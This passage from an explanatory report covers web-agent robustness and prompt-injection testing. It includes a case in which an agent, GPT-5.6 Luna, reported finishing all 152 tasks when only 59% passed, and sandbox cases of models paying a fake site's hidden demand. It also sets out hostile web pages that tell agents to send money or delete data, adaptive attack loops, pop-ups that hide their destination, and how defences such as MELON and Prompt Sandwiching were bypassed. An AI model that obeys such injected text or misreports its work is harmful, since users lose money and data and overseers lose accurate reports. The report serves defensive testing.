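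Some of the malicious pages had serious aims. Unit 42 described 12 cases, including pages that told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes or delete a database. Another page, which advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount, contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this trick worked on an ad checker in real use. In its data, 37.8% of injections were in plain view, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of theirs as invisible. The two teams collected pages differently, but a defence that only removes hidden text would miss a sizeable share of the attempts.

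Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the closest thing to a working theft. Zscaler, another security company, found a website posing as documentation for a Python package. In hidden text, the site's owner told agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave payment details. The owner had also filled the site with search keywords so that agents looking for help would find it. The rate for random pages therefore understates the risk for some tasks. Zscaler then built its own agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. Four paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but the test ran in a sandbox with no real money.

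Accounts of this work have overstated it. Zscaler wrote of "measurable real-world impact", and an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), reported financial losses. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger sums than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that those payments came from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent made it. The reports also can't simply be added together, because the running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's.

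Zscaler's other case shows the value of information that an attacker can't alter. A fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden text claiming it was the official site. One of the 26 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted this claim when it saw only the fake page, and another, GPT-5.4, accepted it when it saw the fake page alongside other sources. When the material included the real DeBank site, none of the models accepted the fake as official.

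## Testing a web agent on pages altered without an attacker

Most changes to a website have nothing to do with agents, so a developer can start by testing ordinary changes, such as a redesign, a slow page or a new pop-up. These tests are simpler than attack tests because the changes don't react to what the agent does. They also provide a baseline for attack tests. If an agent fails many more tasks whenever any pop-up appears, a hostile pop-up has to cause a larger drop in the success rate before the tester can blame the hostile wording.

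### Comparing the same tasks in pairs

An agent's score on an altered site means little by itself, because the tasks there may simply be harder. The tester needs the same tasks on two versions of the site, with as few other differences as possible. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, hold four things fixed: the goal, the entities involved (such as a product or an account), the functions needed to complete the task, and the test of success. For the kettle task, the procedure might be:

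1. Write the goal and a check on the outcome, such as "the basket contains one steel kettle and nothing else".
2. Copy the site and change one thing, for example by replacing the price slider with a box for typing a maximum price.
3. Confirm that both versions stock the same kettle at the same price, and that a person can complete the task on each.
4. Reset both versions to the same starting state and run the agent on each, with the same model, agent program, page view and step limit.
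5. Repeat this for many tasks and count how often the two outcomes differ, in each direction.

Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, built pairs like this on six mock sites in Russian, including a hotel search and a rail-ticket shop. They wrote 65 tasks by hand and derived 87 variants from 25 of them. In 82 variants, only one setting differs from the original. For example, the agent picks a departure date from a pop-up calendar in one version and types it into a date field in the other. For each control $w$, they define a *sensitivity gap*:

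$$\Delta_w=\text{success on the originals that have a variant of }w-\text{success on those variants}$$

Leaving out the originals without such a variant keeps the mix of tasks the same for originals and variants. The published results cover 24 combinations of model and agent program but don't separate originals from variants, so they don't yet show which controls agents have trouble with.

They do show why steps 1 and 4 matter. The mock sites log events such as adding an item to the basket, and the success test uses only this log. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in an agent program called OpenManus, reported finishing all 152 tasks, but only 59% passed this test. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 57% of the tasks in one agent program and 82% in another, so a tester who changed the program along with the page could easily mistake one effect for the other.

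### Deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose an agent attempts 149 tasks once on each version of a site. It passes 40 tasks only on the clean pages and 12 only on the altered ones. The other 97 have the same outcome on both. *McNemar's test* uses only the 52 tasks whose outcomes differ. If the change made no difference overall, about half of the 52 should fall each way. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from even:

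$$\frac{(40-12)^2}{40+12}=\frac{784}{52}\approx 15.1$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 10,000 tests, so the change almost certainly hurt this agent. The net loss is 28 tasks, or 18.8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The statistic depends on the separate counts of losses and gains as well as the difference between them. With 74 losses and 46 gains, the net loss would be the same, but the statistic would be only 6.5 because the agent's results would be more erratic.

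The 12 gains may be tasks that the change made easier, or tasks that the agent failed on the clean page by chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. Agents that could solve a task often failed it in some of the five runs, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Finding out which tasks a change broke therefore takes several runs on both versions of the page.

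McNemar's test also assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks on the same site usually aren't. If all 40 losses came from two sites where the search box had moved, they would be closer to two independent failures than to 40. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) simulated how much this matters for benchmarks of agents that use apps. They computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling the results. When they resampled only repeated runs, the intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling the page variants raised this to 56%, and adding the tasks brought it to 95%.

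To compare agents with different clean scores, Rabanser and colleagues use an *environment-robustness score*:

$$R_{\text{env}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on altered versions}}{\text{accuracy on clean versions}},\,1\right)$$

If the agent in the example passed 50 tasks on both versions, its totals would be 90 and 62, and its score would be 62/90, or 0.69. The score is useful only alongside the clean accuracy, since an agent that passes just two tasks on each version gets a perfect 1. Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 when Rabanser and colleagues changed names and data formats in the agents' tools. Those changes were fairly mild, and the researchers note that such changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice.

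### Which changes hurt most

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared changes that affect three stages of an agent's cycle: perceiving the page, choosing an action and having it carried out. They generated ten sites automatically, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, then checked them by hand. Agents attempted 149 tasks in each of seven settings, using screenshots and HTML. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. The eight models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

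| Setting | What changes | GPT-5.2 | Average of eight models | Average steps people took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 55.5% | 54% | 7.0 |
| Noise in the page code | Hidden decoys, fragmented text and redundant structure | 49.6% | 50% | 7.0 |
| Visual distortion | Elements change size, rotate or move | 49.1% | 46% | 7.0 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail at random 35% of the time | 45.5% | 46% | 10.3 |
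| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 39.8% | 43% | 9.7 |
| Announced double click | Some single clicks become double clicks, and a notice explains this | 29.0% | 31% | 7.8 |
| Silent double click | The same change without the notice | 23.4% | 26% | 7.7 |

The people, who were computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint in every setting.

Visual distortion is a covariate shift, while the silent double click is a concept shift, because a single click on the same page now only selects the item. An agent can discover the new rule only by noticing that its click had little effect and trying something else. People worked this out with less than one extra step on average. The agents, however, issued the same action at least twice in a row in 96% of runs, compared with 58% on clean pages, and the longest streak was 92 identical actions. Bai and colleagues conclude that agents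 rely on learned habits about what a click does and don't revise them when the page responds differently.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each gained about 10 points from the notice, but GLM-4.6V gained only 0.3. Even with the notice, every model scored far below its clean result. This may be partly because a click that doesn't work cuts the agent off from every later checkpoint, while a distorted label may affect only one step.

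The order in the table also depends on how strong each change was, and Bai and colleagues tested only one, moderate strength of each. If actions had failed 5% of the time instead of 35%, the failures would presumably have done less harm than the visual distortion.

Newer models show some of the same pattern. In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested 42 kinds of disturbance on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. Six of the seven agent programs used GPT-5.5, and the other used Claude Opus 4.8. All of them did worse on disturbed pages. The five web agents lost between 14% and 43% of their clean success, and the best of them fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. Visual changes again did the least harm:

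| Kind of disturbance | Share of clean success lost |
|---|---|
| Visual, such as blur or hidden elements | 16% |
| Behavioural, such as controls that respond unexpectedly | 23% |
| Logical, such as misleading or contradictory labels | 27% |
| Timing, such as delays and interruptions | 35% |

Changes to how the interface responds, the closest match to the double click, ranked only third here. But these averages depend on what each category contains. The timing category, for example, includes incoming calls and notifications on a phone, which reduced the agents' success rate to zero. In both benchmarks, visual changes matter less than most others, but the worst kind of change differs.

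Wu and colleagues also counted runs in which the agent did something unsafe. Claude's computer-use agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs but in only 78.6% of disturbed ones. A harmless change to a page can therefore lead an agent to act unsafely as well as fail, and a test that records only completed tasks would not detect the unsafe actions.

### Redesigns and new versions

Real redesigns change many things at once. Ishmam and Marino built six designs for each of their three sites, varying how search works, whether long articles have a table of contents, and whether advertisements pop up. Because the 231 goals stay the same, a drop in success shows the effect of a whole redesign, but not which change caused the drop.

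The best text-reading model without extra training was the "thinking" version of Qwen-3 4B, which writes out its reasoning before acting. Using HTML, it completed 29.2% of tasks overall, with rates from 26.2% to 32.0% across designs. This range is weak evidence that the design mattered, because each figure comes from 103 test goals with three runs each. At success rates of 20% to 30%, chance alone could produce a gap of about six points between the best and worst of six equally difficult designs. Chance can't plausibly explain the 18.8-point gap between designs that Qwen-3 VL 8B showed when it used screenshots with numbered marks. Ishmam and Marino tested only open models with up to 12 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

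Cosmetic changes can greatly affect an agent's success rate, even on very easy tasks. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. They built eight versions of each app, including a dark theme, a hard-to-read font and a German translation. The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version. Claude 4 Sonnet's success at sending a message ranged from 75% to 20%. For three of the open models, results varied more than twice as much across versions as across repeated runs on one version, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the difference. However, some versions contained deliberately misleading text, so not every drop came from a harmless change.

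SkillShift-Bench tests agents that learn *skills*, reusable procedures for tasks they have done before. It has 355 tasks on GitLab, Magento and WordPress, which developers, shops and publishers use to run their sites. The agents learn their skills on one version or theme of a system, then work on that version and on another. Each version comes in a clean form, one with altered layout and page code, and one with dialogs that block clicks, which makes six conditions. Chen and colleagues tested four methods of learning skills with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the success rates for ASI, a method that stores skills as programs:

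| | Clean | Altered layout and code | Blocking dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version on which it learned | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Another version | 41.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% |

Moving to another version lowered the score by 12 points, while dialogs alone lowered it by 29. The other three methods also did worse under these changes. In StressWeb, pop-ups lowered scores by only about 11 points on average, so a claim that an agent is "robust to pop-ups" means little unless the tester describes the pop-ups.

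The benchmark is designed to find out when learned skills stop working, but failed skills account for only part of ASI's drop. On the learning version with dialogs, ASI used a skill about 0.29 times per task, and 55% of those uses failed. That is roughly 16 failed uses per 100 tasks, well below the 29 points it lost. The rest of the drop must come largely from the agent's ordinary clicking and typing. The paper also proposes a method of choosing actions that recovers some of the lost success.

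### How these tests can mislead

If a change to a page removes something the task needs, every agent will fail, however robust it is. Tasks can also become impossible as time passes. Booking sites don't accept past dates, so Emelyanov and colleagues' software moves the dates in each task forward before a run. Chen and colleagues checked by hand that every task had a solution in all six conditions.

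Even if people can complete a task, an agent may not be able to, because its program may not offer a necessary action such as double-clicking. In StressWeb, the gains from the notice suggest that at least some agents could double-click. The opposite problem is a task that is already complete when the agent starts. To avoid this, D'Oro and colleagues run the success test on the starting state and discard any version that passes.

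An agent that fails nearly every task on unaltered pages can't do much worse on altered ones, so a small change in its success rate isn't evidence of robustness. In Ishmam and Marino's tests, Qwen-3 VL 8B completed only 0.6% of tasks when it worked from plain screenshots. Its success rate varied by just 1.0 point across designs, far less than with numbered marks.

Comparing only the tasks that an agent passes on clean pages can exaggerate the drop caused by altered pages. Some of those passes were lucky, and the agent would fail some of the tasks on a second run even if the pages stayed the same. The tester should use one set of clean runs to choose the tasks and a fresh set of clean runs on those tasks as the baseline for measuring the drop.

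StressWeb stopped each run after 100 steps. GPT-5.2 used an average of 66.4 steps on clean pages and 95.7 with the silent double click, so most of those runs must have ended at or near the limit. A score at one limit can't distinguish a slow agent from a stuck one. The long streaks of identical actions suggest that many agents were stuck, and running the test again with a higher limit would show whether they were. Wu and colleagues allowed only ten steps. People completed every task within that limit in a pilot study, but an agent that spends several steps closing a pop-up could still run out.

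Wu and colleagues also counted a task as passed if any of three runs succeeded. If each run independently succeeds with probability $p$, the expected score is $1-(1-p)^3$. If a change lowers $p$ from 60% to 40%, a fall of a third, the score falls from 94% to 78%, or only about a sixth. A user who asks for a kettle gets one attempt, and a failed attempt may leave the wrong items in the basket.

**Unrepresentative changes.** As with the image models that Taori and colleagues tested, resistance to artificial changes such as rotated buttons may not carry over to natural ones. The change that lowers success most in a test may also matter less in daily use if it is rare. For example, if 2% of an agent's tasks involved an unexpected double click and 40% involved a pop-up, then with StressWeb's average drops of 28 and 11 points, the double click would lower overall success by about 0.6 points and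 the pop-ups by 4.4.

Testing one change at a time can also miss combined effects. Ullrich and colleagues found that a higher screen resolution usually helped UI-TARS, an agent that works only from screenshots, but made it perform much worse in the dark theme. A tester can try individual changes first to find causes, then realistic combinations.

A developer who keeps testing on the same altered pages may end up with an agent that has memorised them. To show how far memory alone can go, D'Oro and colleagues wrote a script that replays the clicks and typing from an agent's successful runs without using any input from the screen. On OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop tasks, the script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the 70.6% of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose runs it replayed. They then built 15 phone apps in which the data, appearance and starting screen vary from run to run. On these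 apps, the script scored 6.9% and Claude scored 45.7%.

They also compared pairs of versions of these apps that differed in only one respect. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, success rates differed by 9 to 21 points on average, depending on the model and what changed. These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so chance variation inflates them. A developer testing on web pages can get the same protection against memorisation by generating new variants for each round and keeping them out of the training data.

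## Testing a web agent against an attacker who adapts

A redesigned shop stays the same whatever the agent does, but an attacker whose first attempt fails can write another. The simplest attack test leaves out these further attempts. The developer collects injections that other people have written, puts each one into a page once and counts how many succeed. If 1% do, that rate may not hold for other injections, because the collected ones were usually written to fool older models and the developer may have trained the agent or its detector on very similar texts. An *adaptive test* lets the attacker learn from each failure and try again.

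### How to run an adaptive test

For the kettle task and a hostile reviewer, the procedure might be:

1. Fix the limits. The attacker may change the text of one review and nothing else, and the user's request stays the same throughout.
2. Define the goal as a change that a program can check, such as "the basket contains the sponsored kettle".
3. Decide what the attacker knows about the defence, what feedback follows each failure and how many attempts to allow.
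4. Run the agent on a private copy of the shop. If the attack fails, the attacker studies the feedback and rewrites the review. Reset the copy before the next attempt, so that an item left in the basket can't count as a success.
5. Stop when the attacker reaches the goal or runs out of attempts. Then run the winning review several more times, because a single success may be luck.
6. Repeat this for many tasks, and run the same agent on clean pages to see what the defence costs in ordinary use.

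The attacker can be a person or a program. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's attack as a loop. The program proposes some texts, scores each by how close it came to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. The program may have access to the model's parameters, only the probabilities of its outputs, or only its final responses. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limited resources.

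Step 2 relies on the shop's records because a language model acting as judge can also be fooled. If such a judge scores the search, the search may find texts that fool the judge but not the agent. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Image defences that hid their gradients

Researchers learned from experience with image classifiers that tests need to be adaptive. The standard attacks on these classifiers follow the *gradient*, which measures how a slight change to each pixel value affects the loss. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any of the model's mistakes. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the picture reaches the classifier. A tiny change usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The attack has no direction to follow and fails, although adversarial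 versions of the picture still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around this. Let $g$ be the rounding step and $f$ the classifier. Rounding changes a picture very little, so $g(x)\approx x$. The attacker rounds as usual when computing the output, but treats $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

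The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but over many small steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Some defences instead change the picture at random before classifying it, so the attacker averages the gradient over many such random changes.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set. Used alone, those six defences left the classifier with 0% to 9% accuracy under attack. The other two defences trained the model on adversarial examples, and the better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

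Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a test is failing because of hidden gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attacker without the parameters does better than one who has them.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A looser limit on the changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Even with no limit, the attack doesn't always succeed.

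Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case of hidden gradients.

The last sign also suggests a check for web agents. An attacker allowed to rewrite the whole shop, including every price and description, should nearly always get the agent to choose the wrong kettle. If the simulated attacker often fails even then, the search is weak, and the attacker's failure when limited to a single review is poor evidence that the agent is safe.

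### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for the attacks in their original tests. Some were meant to stop prompt injections, and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. These are the results for eight defences against injection:

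| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
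| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

With a benchmark's fixed attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

The successful attacks often made the defence's main assumption false. Prompt Sandwiching is based on the assumption that an injection distracts the model from the user's request, so attacks got past it by presenting the harmful step as something the request required. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still takes the same action, MELON attributes that action to the untrusted text. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only in the first run.

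The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences. The percentages also don't measure how much effort it takes to break a defence. The automated attacks missed weaknesses that people found, so a defence can have many weaknesses even when automated attacks rarely succeed. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

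### BrowseSafe-Adapt: up to 64 attempts per task

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to web pages. Its program, BrowseSafe-Adapt, starts from injections, most of them found on live websites. The researchers ran it on 1,024 tasks with each of seven agents. It tried the original injection first and then revised it, making up to 64 attempts in all.

After each failure, one language model analyzed the record of the agent's run to identify why the attack had failed, and a second model rewrote the injection. The second model could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the rest of the page or the user's task. To avoid producing 64 near-copies, the program kept an archive of different strategies and sometimes started again from the original text. A separate checker compared the agent's answer and the state of the sandbox with a goal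 the researchers had set beforehand.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | Answer-only goals, adapted | State-changing goals, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
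| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. The original injections also ranked the agents in the wrong order. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 against them, but it was the easiest of the seven agents to attack with the adapted ones.

An *answer-only* goal concerns what the agent tells the user, such as which kettle it recommends. A *state-changing* goal requires an action, such as sending a message or editing a file. All seven agents resisted state-changing goals better, and for Sonnet 5 the attacker's success rate was a fifth as high. The overall rates imply that about seven in ten goals were answer-only, so they mostly reflect wrong answers. The last column matters more for a shopping agent with a stored card, while a wrong answer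 is the main harm for an agent that only summarises reviews.

The attacks also tended to succeed on the same tasks. They beat all seven agents on 284 tasks, although the program had searched for attacks against each agent separately. They beat Sonnet 5 on about 314 tasks, so every other agent shared roughly nine in ten of its failures, and replacing one model with another would have done little to prevent those.

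A user may not notice that an attack has succeeded. In an extra test with a detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 194 state-changing attacks succeeded, and in 182 of them the agent also completed the user's task. A tester who checked only whether the task was completed would have passed those 182 runs.

In some ways the test favours the attacker. The program had access to the user's exact request and the agent's behaviour after every failure, information that a reviewer on a real marketplace usually lacks. Chen and colleagues also counted a task as lost if any attempt achieved the attacker's goal, so some successful injections might fail on a second run.

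### What repeated attempts add up to

If 64 attempts each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be $1-0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and this calculation can be wrong in either direction:

| Agent's model | First attempt | 64 independent attempts would give | 64 adaptive attempts gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
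| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The calculation can give too high a figure because tasks differ. If an attack always works on 2% of tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 64. The figure can also be too high because similar wordings tend to fail together.

Treating attempts as independent can underestimate an attacker's success rate, because the attacker learns from each failure. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, the first attempt was an injection written for another purpose, while the tenth drew on explanations of why the previous nine had failed. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate rose from 4% on the first attempt to 79% within eight attempts. Eight independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, would have given 28%.

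How effective a defence looks also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Screening pages with the detector lowered the attacker's success rate against Flash-Lite from 79% to 60% at eight attempts, but only from 94% to 84% at 64. Testers should report results for several attempt limits. If the success rate is still rising at the highest limit, the attacker was still finding new attacks that worked when the test ended.

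### AdaptiveVPI: pop-ups with a concealed destination

Most injections in BrowseSafe++ give the agent explicit instructions. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a pop-up can do harm without any suspicious wording. The pop-ups in its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, make ordinary-looking requests to pass a security check, sign in or allow notifications. The button starts a download or leads to a page that the attacker controls. The button's destination appears in the HTML but not in the screenshot.

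Zhang and colleagues combined six pop-ups with three harmful outcomes on copies of ten websites, which gave 180 pages for each of two agents. One agent worked from screenshots alone, while the other also received a list of the page elements it could use. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters.

The benchmark measures success at three levels:

- *Diversion*: the agent reaches the attacker's page.
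- *Engagement*: it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- *Compromise*: it types into the sign-in form, grants the permission or requests the file before any alarm stops it.

A direct download needs no landing page, so it counts only towards compromise. The levels help a tester see where an attack stopped and whether the defence stopped it. With no defence, the agent with the element list reached the attacker's page in every sign-in or permission run, but in 15% of them it did nothing there. A test that counted arrivals, as TRAP does, would count those runs as successful attacks. With a defence switched on, a tester who counted only compromises might wrongly conclude that the defence had stopped such attacks.

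The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but not its parameters. It had up to ten rounds for each page, including the original version. It could reword the pop-up within its theme and choose between a few backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues then ran each selected page three more times. The table gives the compromise rates:

| Defence | Element list and screenshot: fixed | Adaptive | Screenshot only: fixed | Adaptive |
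|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – | 92% | – |
| WARD, a trained detector, in two sizes | 87–89% | 92–95% | 92% | 96% |
| Simpler detectors (three for the first agent, two for the second) | 89% | 94–96% | 92% | 96–97% |
| SnapGuard, which analyses the image and the words in it | 16% | 81% | 24% | 78% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
| Warnings in the agent's prompt, three versions | 89–94% | 95–97% | 97–99% | 99% |
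| Examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 91% | 95% | 37% | 70% |

Averaged over the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded 92% of the time on each agent. Adaptation explains only part of this, because the fixed pages already beat most of the defences. It made a large difference to the defences that had looked good against the fixed pages, which were SnapGuard on both agents, and DeAction and the examples on the screenshot-only agent. SnapGuard's good result was partly an accident, because nearly all its alarms came from a measure of image complexity, and plain borders in the first agent's screenshots were enough to trigger it.

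Results on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In VPI-Bench, an older benchmark, the pop-ups state the malicious task openly. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced the compromise rate of the agent with the element list from 35% to zero on those pages. But WARD stopped almost none of the attacks that used the new pop-ups, even before any adaptation. After Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on their own pages, it blocked the fixed attacks but raised many false alarms.

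To test transfer, they took the pages that had compromised Qwen in at least two of three runs and showed them to two other models, with no further search:

| Model | Element list and screenshot | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 84% | 92% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 95% | 84% |

These are average compromise rates with the defences on. An attacker can therefore practise on one agent and attack another. But both models did almost as badly on the same pages with no defence, so the result may reflect how readily such agents click on pop-ups more than how well the attacker's refinements carry over.

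All three models are small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for leading ones. The attacker ran on the same 8-billion-parameter model and had only ten rounds, so a stronger attacker might do better against these defences.

### Results in laboratories' system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results in *system cards*, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. Their figures are hard to compare because the tests differ in setting, budget and safeguards:

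| Model (2026) | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
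| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, counted per attempt | 3.77% |

The test conditions made a large difference for Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that it never failed when tested on code but failed in most cases when tested on a graphical interface. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarizes the Fable 5 result and compares it with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The difference is a real improvement in coding but weak evidence about browsing. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers adaptive attacks on coding, computer use and browser use separately, and adds a live bug bounty.

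The Opus 4.6 results also confirm that attempts aren't independent. At 17.8% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The actual rate was below 79% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been far harder than others.

The Decoder took the Opus 5 figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The Gray Swan test offers one of the fairer comparisons available because both models faced the same attack budget. The success rate was 2.0% against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the browser test's 129 scenarios, which is encouraging. But even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and that bound would apply only to attackers like the one in the test.

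OpenAI's attacker is a model called GPT-Red, which the company trained through self-play to find prompt injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks typed directly by the user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while those hidden in web pages, emails and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time. The lower rate is a poor measure of a web agent's main risk, which comes from hidden attacks.

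Both companies have released newer models since these tests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a separate section on prompt injection.

These single-digit rates aren't directly comparable with the 65% reported in BrowseSafe-Adapt. OpenAI's 3.77% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded against a later model, while the 65% is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 64 tailored attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5. A developer choosing between the two models would have to run the same attacker against both, with the same goals, budget and safeguards.

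## Training a model to withstand altered inputs

In *adversarial training*, a developer trains a model on pages that make the agent fail and keeps searching for new ones as the model learns. The search continues because an adaptive attacker will look for pages outside the set already used for training.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

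$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $A(x)$, as before, for the altered inputs that an attacker could make from $x$. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an input from $A(x)$, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep that loss low.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. On CIFAR-10, pixel values run from 0 to 255, and they let the attacker change each value by at most 8. Their procedure was:

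1. Take a batch of training pictures and shift every pixel value by a random amount within the limit.
2. For each value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each value has had seven moves.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
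6. Take the next batch and attack the new weights from scratch.

To see what one update does, suppose an agent scores each button on a page using two inputs, where $x_1$ measures how well the label fits the request and $x_2$ measures how orange the button is. The weights are 1 and 3, and the correct button has $x=(1,\,0.2)$, so its score is 1.6. The loss, $\max(0,\,1-\text{score})$, is therefore zero, and ordinary training would leave the weights unchanged.

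Now let an attacker lower each input by up to 0.3. The worst case is $x'=(0.7,\,-0.1)$, which scores 0.4 and has a loss of 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update adds half of $x'$ to the weights:

$$(1,\,3)+0.5\times(0.7,\,-0.1)=(1.35,\,2.95)$$

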